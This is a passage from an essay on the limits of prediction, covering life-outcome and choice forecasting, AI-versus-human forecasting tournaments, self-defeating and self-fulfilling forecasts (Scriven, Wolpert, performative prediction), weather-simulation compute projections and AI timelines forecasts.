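It is also unclear whether chaos amplifies atomic noise enough to affect behaviour. If the noise averages out at some level, a forecaster can ignore everything below that level. The eye does something like this, since a single light-sensitive cell can respond to one photon but the retina seems to signal the brain only after about ten. If the noise never averages out, thermal noise in the brain eventually changes what a person does, and even a perfect brain scan would give only probabilities.

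AI Impacts concludes that nobody could completely predict a human brain. That is probably right about the exact pattern of firing, but most questions about people don't depend on it. For example, a commuter can catch the 8:15 train every day even if their neurons fire chaotically. RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) describes a computational analysis in which chaos helps a brain calculate probabilities, so some of the chaos may even help people behave in orderly ways.

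### Predicting lives

Since no instrument can record the starting state of a living brain, forecasters have to work from what people say and do. The Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, tested how far such data go. Researchers had followed more than 4,000 American families from a child's birth and had collected nearly 13,000 variables about them by the time the child was nine. The organisers asked 160 teams to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams could see the outcomes for half the families, and the organisers scored them on others with

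R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true outcome, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average outcome in the data the teams could see. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who guesses the average for everybody scores 0.

The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even at 0.2, the typical error is only 11% smaller than it would be from always guessing the average. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well as the best entries. The teams used very different methods, yet their predictions were closer to each other than to the truth, which suggests that the data limited accuracy more than the methods did. Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families and concluded that forecasters should expect many life outcomes to stay unpredictable, even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

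Four thousand families is a small sample for machine learning. The Danish model life2vec (2023) used registry data on about six million people. It treats a life as a sequence of events, such as a diagnosis, a new job or a pay rise, and learns from these sequences much as a language model learns from sentences. Its best-known task was to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. It did about 11% better than the methods it was compared with, and it was right about 78% of the time in a test group where half the people had died.

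That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because in the real population far fewer than half of people die within four years. Suppose 1.5% of this age group die in that time, and the model is right 78% of the time both for them and for the survivors. Then only about one in twenty of its predictions of death would be correct. An insurer could use such odds, but they are little help in predicting whether a particular person will die.

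### Predicting choices

Choices in a laboratory should be easier to predict, because the experimenter decides what the options are. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama trained further on more than 10 million choices that 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Given a description of an experiment and a person's choices so far, Centaur predicts the next choice. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than the models psychologists had built for particular tasks. On average, it gave about 64% probability to the choice a person made, compared with about 57% for the psychologists' models.

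Critics doubt that Centaur works the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test where people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with misleading ones, and Centaur often still made the choices that fitted the original task. This suggests that it relied on patterns in the data and made little use of the instructions.

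Sabrina Namazova and colleagues found a fault in Centaur that matters even to a forecaster who cares only about accurate predictions. When Centaur continued an experiment from its own earlier choices instead of a real person's, its behaviour systematically diverged from human behaviour. Predicting a person's next choice is therefore much easier than predicting a long series of their choices.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, which limits how accurately any model can predict their answers. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews with about 1,000 Americans and had it answer a social survey as each of them would. It matched 69% of their answers. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated only 81% of their original answers.

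### Forecasting tournaments

Software has recently improved much faster at predicting public events. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a seasonal tournament, the Metaculus Cup, in which people and AI programs give probabilities for questions such as how much Brent crude will cost or whether an American state will restrict data centres. In September 2026 an AI won for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The human entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world, and the Cup's questions extend only four months ahead.

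A second Metaculus series, FutureEval, uses a stronger human team. It compares the combined forecast of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their past accuracy, with that of the ten best AI programs, or bots, which qualify on a separate set of questions. In spring 2026 the two teams had 99 questions in common. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it together. The bots answered in the last hour and a half without seeing the professionals' forecasts.

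For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

S = 100 × ln(p_bots / p_pros)

where each p is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. If a strike takes place after the professionals gave it 70% and the bots 57%, the bots score about −20. Equal forecasts score zero.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
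| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which reports a p-value of 0.935. The last interval in the table is calculated from that p-value. The professionals' lead of 0.26 points means that when the bots gave the true outcome a 70% probability, the professionals typically gave it about 70.2%. Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. Four of the ten beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

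Although the averages were nearly tied, the professionals had the better forecast on 64% of the questions in spring. When the bots won, they often won by a larger margin, according to Metaculus. The bots did better on questions that asked for a number and worse on the others, though these samples were small.

### How far both sides are from perfect

A relative score doesn't measure how good either side is. Forecasters often measure that with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

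ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters, the top performers in forecasting tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped run. Half its questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and for these, forecasters see the current price or crowd forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 on 57 such questions from July 2024. Someone who was 91% sure about every question, and right 91% of the time, would score about the same. On Metaculus's scale, an omniscient forecaster would beat that person by about 31 points per question, a bigger lead than the professionals ever had over the bots.

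ForecastBench adjusts these scores for difficulty and converts them to an index on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50. In August 2026, the best AI system, Cassi, scored 76.6 on market questions, and the superforecasters scored 75.6. Repeating the market price that ForecastBench had shown would have scored about 71. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than that price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. ForecastBench's simple bots score 68.1 when given the price and 51.5 without it.

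So the simple bots, at least, get nearly all their accuracy on these questions from other forecasters. This supports a complaint by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. Its *Not So Fast* notes that one language model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices the model saw. In a Financial Times test on American interest rates, an AI system matched the market, but only by relying heavily on market prices. Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters answered once, in 2024, and mostly alone, while the AI systems kept improving. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable with time and promises a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

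### A ceiling, or a crossing point?

Metaculus's professional forecasters may already predict its questions nearly as well as anyone could, in which case the bots have caught up and reached the same limit. Or the bots may match the professionals only briefly before surpassing them. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027.

The trend so far is slight evidence for a ceiling. The bots gained almost 19 points in the roughly nine months before spring 2026. At that rate they would have been seven or eight points ahead by summer, a little above the top of the summer interval. But the 2025 figure is uncertain by almost nine points either way, and catching up may be easier than pulling ahead. A logarithmic score penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a bot can gain a lot just by avoiding them.

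Other evidence favours a crossing point. Metaculus ran two versions of each of eight language models on the same spring questions, and the version that reasoned for longer did better in every case. More computing was still improving the forecasts, although these were simple bots that performed well below the professionals. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks language models are close to the best people on social and political questions and still improving dramatically with more computing. A year earlier, he had written that they couldn't compete. He works with a company that sells AI forecasts, but he changed his mind because of the evidence.

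A lasting tie would also mean that ten people with three days per question had reached the limit of what anyone could know. That would be a remarkable coincidence, so a crossing point seems slightly more likely than a lasting tie.

If the bots are on their way to surpassing human forecasters, their score against the professionals should turn positive within a few seasons and keep rising, and they should push people out of the individual top ten, where professionals held six places in summer. If forecasting accuracy has a ceiling, the score should stay near zero while the models improve, newer models should stop beating older ones on the same questions, and the two teams' probabilities should grow more alike.

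A small lead would take years to detect. With 99 questions, the spring result had a margin of error of 3.6 points, so confirming a one-point lead would take about 1,300 questions, or 13 seasons of that size. The current Metaculus Cup, which ends on 1 January 2027, can't confirm such a lead alone. Human forecasters also use AI for research, and if the professionals rely on it more as it improves, the gap between them and AI could stay small even if accuracy has not reached a ceiling.

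Harder questions would be a better test of AI forecasting. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which leaves little room for anyone to improve on the market price. If AI pulls ahead on harder questions, then the choice of questions was limiting its results, but otherwise the events themselves may limit how well anyone can predict them.

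### Language models instead of simulated societies

These bots forecast by prompting language models, and none of them simulates a society. Metaculus's in-house bots search the news and put the results into a prompt of about 30 lines. They then ask an ordinary language model for a probability five times and combine the answers. The prompt includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. More elaborate bots split a question into parts or have several models debate it. The developer of the bot that won the September Cup spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four startups that had together raised more than $15 million.

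Most of the skill of specialised forecasting systems seems to come from the general-purpose models they are built on. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, puts their lead over ordinary chatbots at about six months.

The best programs for forecasting human affairs are built on the same models that write code and prove theorems, whereas the best weather programs only forecast weather. Better forecasts of world events therefore come with progress towards AGI, which counts against the idea that special-purpose software could become nearly omniscient without AGI.

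The tournaments also leave out many questions that a near-omniscient predictor would have to answer. Decision-makers mostly want to know what will happen if they do something. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI did significantly worse on these conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year ago. Even a correct answer can mislead decision-makers about cause and effect. For example, if a party tends to win elections during recessions, its victory predicts a bad economy even though it doesn't cause one.

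History runs only once, so nobody can check what would have happened otherwise. The institute's researchers are therefore testing AI on Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. Long-range forecasts are hard to check because the researchers would have to wait decades for the answers. Forecasters have also done badly on AI itself. In the summer of 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it did.

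### Sotala's case for better-than-human prediction

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) addresses the objection that uncertainty limits what any intelligence can do. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence had argued that errors accumulate as a forecast reaches further ahead, until more computing power no longer helps. Sotala accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to think people are near them.

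He points out that people can follow only a few causes at once. The psychologist Gary Klein found that mental simulations usually involve about three causal factors and six steps. One professor predicted the course of Poland's economy after communism fairly well from inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate, but he expected unemployment to rise faster than it did because he overestimated the government's willingness to close unproductive factories. An AI could track thousands of factors, research many of them in parallel and correct its model after each mistake.

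Small improvements in forecasting may also let people predict events much further ahead. Superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days ahead, though at least some of them spent only a few hours a day forecasting. In weather forecasting, each extra day of useful forecast has come with about a hundredfold increase in computing. Political forecasts may be easier to improve because most people are far from the limit of what can be predicted, and the gains should shrink as forecasters approach it.

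Sotala adds that subjects can become more predictable as tools improve. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology. By 2015, software could judge people's personalities from their Facebook likes slightly better than their friends could. He expects AI to get much further with individuals, and the language-model experiments since then partly support this. But a personality profile describes how someone usually behaves, and the Fragile Families results show that even thousands of facts about a family do little to predict what will happen to it.

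Sotala is more cautious about rare events that change history. Superforecasters may be unable to foresee an attack like that of September 11, 2001, but once it has happened they can predict many of its consequences, such as whether the United States will threaten war. An AI could do the same faster and better. Sotala concludes that it could outmanoeuvre people by adapting quickly, without having to foresee everything.

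The tournaments since 2024 fit the first part of his case, because bots that research many angles at once have caught up with very good human forecasters, but they have not yet shown that AI can do much better. Even if it can, some events will probably remain unpredictable. Sotala cites a thought experiment by Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who asked how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The sex of each child depended on which sperm reached the egg, and no forecaster, however intelligent, could have known that from public records in 1870.

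## When the forecaster is part of what it forecasts

People who hear a forecast of their own behaviour can act on it and make it wrong, and no amount of data or computing power can prevent this. Even a very simple machine can do the same if it is given a prediction of its own behaviour.

### The contrary lamp

In one thought experiment, a predictor must announce at 11:59 whether a lamp will be on at noon by pressing a button marked "on" or "off". A circuit detects which button it pressed and puts the lamp in the opposite state at noon, so the prediction is always wrong. Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, describes a version with a red and a blue bulb. Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, notes that it isn't hard to show that such devices are physically possible.

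The predictor will be wrong even with the position of every particle in the room and unlimited computing power. Foreseeing the trick and reversing its answer before pressing a button doesn't help, because the circuit does the opposite of whichever button it finally presses. If P is 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", a correct prediction would have to satisfy P = 1 − P, and neither value does.

A predictor that keeps silent can do better. If the lamp stays off when nobody presses a button, a predictor that presses nothing and writes "off" in a locked notebook will be right. It can even tell someone in another building, as long as doing so doesn't affect the lamp.

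A predictor that answers one second after noon is also right, but it only reports what has happened. If it answers a hundredth of a second before noon, it may be right because the circuit is too slow to react, and a faster circuit would make it wrong again. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) think a forecast with so little notice hardly counts as one, so they fix the time of the announcement in advance.

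The lamp is deterministic. If the predictor always presses "off" when it can't find a consistent answer, an onlooker can work out that the lamp will be on at noon. The predictor can work this out too, but can't announce it with the buttons. Rummens and Cuypers conclude that determinism makes everything predictable only for an observer outside the universe, whose forecasts have no physical effects. Inside the universe, the starting state and the laws of physics fix both what the predictor announces and what the lamp does, but nothing guarantees that the two will match.

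### Popper, MacKay and Scriven

In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that even in classical physics a machine can't fully predict its own future. One of his reasons was that it can't contain enough information about itself. Another, based on Kurt Gödel's work on statements that a mathematical system can't prove, was that a machine can't always predict whether it will be able to answer a question about its own consistency. Rummens and Cuypers reply that the machine's builders could make it print an error message whenever it is given such a question, which would make its response easy to predict.

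In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, the brain researcher Donald MacKay imagines an observer who knows everything about your brain and predicts whether you will choose porridge or prunes for breakfast. If the observer tells you the prediction, hearing it changes the brain state it was based on. The observer can revise the prediction to allow for that change, then allow for the effect of the revision, and so on. MacKay thought this would never end, though he accepted that an observer who kept quiet could be right.

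Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that a prediction of someone's behavior may fail even if it is kept secret from them. Suppose a person wants above all to prove the predictor wrong, has the same data and can repeat the predictor's calculation. That person can work out the prediction and do something else. Scriven concluded that nobody could rationally predict such a choice, even in secret.

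Scriven's argument takes for granted that both the predictor and the person being predicted can finish their calculations. In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, David Lewis and Jane Richardson saw no reason to believe this. The predictor has to work out what the person will calculate, while the person has to repeat the predictor's calculation, so the work each must do depends on how much the other does. If only the predictor finishes, its secret prediction is correct, but if only the person finishes, the predictor has to guess.

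They accepted that for every predictor there could be some person who defeats it, but not that one person could defeat every predictor. That concession rules out a predictor that is right about everything. But their reply also means that this argument doesn't rule out accurate secret forecasts by a predictor with far more computing power than the people it studies. The lamp needs no computing power because the predictor gives it the forecast.

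### Wolpert's theorems

In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), David Wolpert, then at NASA, turned this kind of argument into mathematics. He considers any device that someone can set up with a yes-or-no question and that then gives an answer, such as a computer, a telescope or a scientist using either. If the question is "Will your answer to this question be no?", the device will be wrong whether it answers yes or no.

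The question doesn't have to mention the device's answer. The laws of physics determine what the universe will become by noon from each state it could be in at 11:00 with the device displaying "yes". We can call the resulting set of states H. If we ask the device to display at 11:00 whether the universe will be outside H at noon, either answer will be wrong. If it displays "yes", the universe will be inside H, and if it displays "no", the universe will be outside, because in classical physics two different states never become the same state.

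In formal terms, let U be the set of all complete histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. A device is a pair of functions (X, Y) on U. For a history u, X(u) is how the device is set up, including the question, and Y(u) is its answer, with 1 for yes and −1 for no. Let Γ(u) be the fact in question, such as the weather at noon. The device "infers" Γ if for every possible value γ there is a setup x such that, in every history with X(u) = x,

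Y(u) = 1 exactly when Γ(u) = γ

The first theorem is that for every device there is some Γ it can't infer. The proof takes Γ to be the device's own answer, Y, and γ to be −1. To infer Y, the device would need a setup in which it answers yes exactly when it answers no, which is impossible.

The proof doesn't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of computers, so the theorem holds even in a deterministic universe containing a computer of unlimited power. Answering after the event, which works with the lamp, doesn't help here. Even typing the correct answer into the computer beforehand makes no difference, because the question is about the computer's own final output.

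A second theorem concerns two devices that people can set up independently of each other, which Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, calls Bob and Alice. Suppose someone asks Bob whether Alice's answer is "yes", and asks Alice whether Bob's answer is "no". Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so at least one of them is wrong.

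Wolpert also defines "strong" inference, in which one device can emulate another. For every setup of the second device, the first can force it into that setup and correctly answer any question about its output. No two devices can strongly infer each other. If they could, device 1 would have a setup A in which it always gives the same answer as device 2. Device 2 would have a setup that forces device 1 into A and gives the opposite answer, so the two answers would have to be both the same and opposite.

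Wolpert concludes that no universe can contain more than one device that can strongly infer all the others. Devices can still form a chain, in which one emulates a second and the second emulates a third. Scriven had already reached a similar conclusion about gods, writing that omniscience is compatible only with monotheism.

### What the theorems leave open

In the Scientific American article *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that this limit on predictors inside the universe "always seemed pretty obvious to me". He doubted that Laplace would have disagreed, though he thought it useful to spell out the assumptions. The physicist Philippe Binder went further than Wolpert and suggested that physicists can hope only for a "theory of almost everything". That doesn't seem to follow, since the theorem concerns facts that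 differ between histories under the same laws, not the laws themselves.

The first theorem also makes no ordinary question unanswerable. Wolpert proves that for any single Γ, some possible device infers it. The theorem guarantees only that each device has something it can't infer, and the example in the proof is the device's own answer. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that the older paradox of revealed predictions has no bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable.

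If a small chance of error is allowed, the second theorem rules out almost nothing. Wolpert constructs a case in which two devices infer each other with accuracy as close to perfect as anyone likes, because they are hardly ever asked the clashing pair of questions at the same time. The limit is stronger if the questions are independent and each device gets either of its two questions half the time. On a scale where 0 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect, the product of the two accuracies then can't exceed 1/4, so two equally good devices can each be right at most three times in four.

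### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

MacKay's endless series of allowances can come to an end. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed this for prices, and Herbert Simon showed it for elections. Suppose 54% of voters would choose a candidate if nobody published a forecast, and a pollster knows this. Some voters like to back the winner, so every point by which the forecast exceeds 50% adds 0.4 points to the candidate's vote. If F is the published forecast and V the actual vote, both in per cent, then

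V = 54 + 0.4 × (F − 50)

If the pollster publishes 54%, the candidate gets 55.6%. If the pollster allows for this and publishes 55.6%, the candidate gets 56.24%. Each correction is smaller than the last, and the forecasts settle at about 56.7%, where the forecast and the vote agree. If voters prefer the underdog, 0.4 becomes −0.4, and the forecast and the vote agree at about 52.9%.

Simon's argument doesn't depend on these numbers. A forecast of 0% can't be too high and a forecast of 100% can't be too low, so if V changes with F without jumps, some forecast from 0% to 100% must be exactly right. This forecast is called a fixed point.

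Scriven objected that the vote might jump when the forecast crosses 50%, because the predicted winner changes there. Suppose a candidate would get 52% without a forecast, but would lose five points if a forecast showed them winning. Any forecast above 50% then produces a vote of 47%, and any other forecast produces 52%, so no forecast is right. If the candidate started with 57%, a forecast of 52% would come true. In a large electorate, people would probably react to slightly different forecasts, so the vote would be more likely to fall steeply but continuously than to jump. Some forecast would then come true, but it would predict close to a tie.

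When a forecast affects its own outcome, there is probably still a consistent answer in most cases, meaning a forecast that comes true once it is announced. Rummens and Cuypers think there usually isn't one. Suppose a forecaster announces whether a lamp will be on or off. The lamp can respond in four ways: always on, always off, the same as the announcement, or the opposite. Only the last has no consistent answer. With many possible outcomes and a randomly picked reaction to each forecast, there is a consistent answer about 63% of the time.

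Sometimes several different forecasts would each come true if announced. If the lamp does whatever the predictor announces, the predictor is right whatever it says, but it is choosing the outcome. A trusted forecast that a bank will fail can start the run that ruins it, while a forecast that the bank is safe might also have come true. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, a forum post, points out that a predictor could make self-fulfilling predictions without any concept of itself. Its model of the world only has to include some forecaster whose predictions always seem to come true.

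### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction*, a 2020 machine-learning paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, studies what happens when a company trains a model, people react to its predictions, and the company retrains it on the new data. Let D(θ) be the data that result from using a model with parameters θ. The model is "performatively stable" if θ gives the lowest average error on D(θ), so that retraining changes nothing.

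Suppose a navigation app predicts that a road will take f minutes. Drivers avoid the road when f is high, so it actually takes 45 − 0.5f minutes. If the app first predicts 40 and then always predicts the last actual travel time, its forecasts run 40, 25, 32.5, 28.75 and so on, approaching a stable value of 30. If drivers react more strongly and the road takes 75 − 1.5f minutes, a forecast of 30 would still come true. But an app that starts at 32 next predicts 27, then 34.5, then 23.25, moving further from 30 each time.

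Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

where ε measures how strongly the data react to the model, γ how sharply the error rises away from its minimum, and β how quickly the slope of the error changes. In the navigation example, with squared error, this means that changing the forecast by one minute must change the real journey by less than a minute.

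In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues showed that even when a self-consistent forecast exists, the usual ways of rewarding accuracy can encourage a forecaster to publish a different one, because some outcomes are easier to predict than others. For yes-or-no questions, they found scoring rules that bring the highest-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to a self-consistent one if the forecast's influence is limited. They also proved that this is impossible in general with three or more outcomes.

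In 2025 Perdomo showed that a forecaster can always make predictions that are accurate in a statistical sense, however people react, but that such predictions are often undesirable. The contrary lamp suggests why. Suppose it now comes on whenever the announced chance of light is below 50%. If a forecaster announces 49% on half the days and 51% on the rest, the lamp will be lit on half the days, so the average forecast is right, but the individual forecasts are useless to anyone deciding whether to bring a torch.

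### Where the problem matters

The problem hardly affects forecasts of planetary motion. Rummens and Cuypers note that astronomers can ignore the gravitational effect of their own calculations on Jupiter's orbit. Weather is more sensitive, and a supercomputer's waste heat will eventually change which storms form. But errors in the starting data are far larger than this disturbance and ruin the forecast first.

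People can still make a physical forecast fail by acting on it. Scriven's example is a comet that someone destroys because it was predicted to return. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour, so a forecast of an asteroid impact might now lead people to prevent the impact.

Many forecasts about people have little effect either. Wisconsin's schools have long used software to predict which pupils will fail to graduate. Perdomo and other colleagues found in 2023 that the software accurately ranked pupils by risk, but they couldn't tell whether it had raised graduation rates. Forecasting tournaments mostly avoid the problem too, since few people change their plans because of a bot's forecast.

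Markets are much harder to forecast. If everyone trusts a forecast that a share will rise from 100 to 120 euros next Friday, they will buy it today and the price will rise at once. The forecast may still be right about Friday's price, but it will be wrong about when the rise happens. A public forecast of short-term price changes can stay accurate only if it leaves traders little to gain. The owner of a secret forecast can profit from it, though large trades may reveal it. In politics, a party that learns it is forecast to lose can change its leader or its programme, and such decisions may produce the sort of jump that Scriven described.

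The middle reading of near-omniscience includes definite forecasts of prices and choices, so it can't hold for every forecast that the people concerned hear. This doesn't rule out the weak reading, which requires only the best possible forecast.

Rival predictors face the strictest limits. Two companies or armies that try to predict each other can't both be sure of succeeding, and Lewis and Richardson's argument suggests that the one with more computing power has the advantage. The weaker side can defend itself by choosing at random, as Scriven also described. If an attacker uses a quantum random number generator to pick one of five cities, the defender has at most a one-in-five chance of guessing which. Wentworth's exception for quantum noise then applies to a decision as large as which city to attack.

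## Which would come first

Simulating the air on a finer grid takes a certain number of doublings of compute, so an assumed growth rate gives a date when that simulation would become possible. The rate most favourable to the timing claim is that of AI chips, whose total capacity grows about 2.5-fold a year. The table applies this rate to the ICON model's simulation of the Earth on a 1.25 km grid, starting from December 2026 and keeping ICON's speed of about 146 simulated days per day. Where a row gives a range, the lower figure assumes a finer horizontal grid and a shorter time step, and the higher figure also assumes thinner layers of air.

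| Grid spacing | Time needed | Power needed, with the best ordinary chips | Lead time gained from the smaller eddies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 m | 8 to 10 years (2034 to 2036) | 0.2 to 2 gigawatts, at most a large power station | About 40 minutes |
| 1.25 m | 22 to 30 years (2049 to 2057) | From 60 times the world's electricity to slightly more than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth | About 10 minutes more |
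| 1.25 mm | 60 years (2087) | About 550 times the Sun's output | About half a minute more |

The power figures assume that ordinary chips achieve all of the roughly six doublings in efficiency they probably have left. A forecaster could save power by running the model more slowly. At ten times real time, which would produce a ten-day forecast in one day, the metre-scale grid would still need at least four times the world's electricity.

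The last column comes from the formula for how quickly eddies turn over. With a typical rate of friction, an eddy 1.25 km wide turns over in about 19 minutes, one 125 metres wide in about four minutes and one 1.25 metres wide in 12 seconds. Adding the turnover times of successively smaller eddies, as in the sum behind Lorenz's limit, gives the gains in the table. These gains also require instruments that measure every one of those eddies at the start of the forecast, which nobody has. A finer grid could also simulate storms better and so bring forecasters closer to the atmosphere's apparent limit, perhaps five days beyond today's range, but it wouldn't change the limit itself.

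The dates assume that the trend lasts and that AI chips work as well for simulation as for AI. The trend can't last long enough to reach the lower two rows. If AI data centers use about 40 gigawatts today and their chips' efficiency doubles every two to three years, then increasing their computing power 2.5-fold a year would, in seven or eight years, require as much electricity as the whole world now generates. A 125-metre simulation needs only a small part of that electricity, so it could still arrive roughly on schedule if somebody paid for it.

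The second assumption is doubtful too, because simulations depend on memory speed and often on 64-bit arithmetic. If climate modellers' computing power grows tenfold per decade, as RealClimate assumed, the 125-metre grid will take 30 to 40 years to reach. If it grows only as fast as the HPCG record, which doubles about every twelve years, the grid will take 120 years.

Even the generous dates apply only to forecasts of the atmosphere. Nobody has equations for an election that a computer could solve on a finer grid, so we can't use doublings of computing power to estimate a date for the part of the middle reading that concerns people.

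### The earliest forecasts for AI

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). By this the group means AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world if it couldn't have both. The group also sees a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

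The first of these would supply the machine that Good's argument requires, one that can take over the work of improving machines, but neither is itself an intelligence explosion. One method Lifland and colleagues use, a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, goes further and predicts superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can drive an explosion.

Their main evidence is an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at the AI company Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI). METR's best guess is that Anthropic now improves its AI about twice as fast as a year ago, at least on easily measured tasks, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use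 of its own AI in research.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's estimate that AI is making progress 1.7 times faster. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. Most of their simpler methods now put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to cases that match the speed-up, gives a median of February 2027.

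The forecast dates have moved a lot in one year. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved one member's median date for an "automated coder", which replaces software engineers but not researchers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The November update relies heavily on one company and one investigation, and acknowledges that it was published quickly and may contain errors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

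If the early forecasts are right, simulation has almost no time to improve before an intelligence explosion. Growing 2.5-fold a year, computing power would double fewer than three times by the end of 2028, which would reduce ICON's grid spacing from 1.25 km to about 700 or 800 metres.

### Trends and tests that give no date

METR also measures an AI model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons double about every 3.6 months on a set of mostly software tasks. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours. If the trend continued, they would reach 2,000 hours, or one working year, in late 2028.

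Uncertainty about the exact lengths would hardly change such a date. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A systematic error in the human working times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is about four months of progress at the present pace. METR may also have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time itself, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

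It is harder to tell what a time horizon implies about an intelligence explosion. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it is unclear what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. A model could finish year-long programming tasks and still be poor at deciding what to research.

Real work is also messier than test tasks. Ramez Naam, whose argument from complexity theory Branwen had answered, uses company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks inside OpenAI and Google than the time-horizon charts imply, and that the gap is growing. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October 2026 its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. That puts their time horizon at roughly a tenth of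 METR's best figure.

However, OpenAI's numbers also show fast growth. In March its agents succeeded on 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they succeeded on 35% of tasks twice as long. At that level of success, the length of task they could complete more than doubled in seven months. Naam finds much slower growth at a stricter standard, 80% success, and his figures may be the better guide to when companies can leave agents unsupervised. If real work lags the tests only by a constant factor of ten, the delay is about a year.

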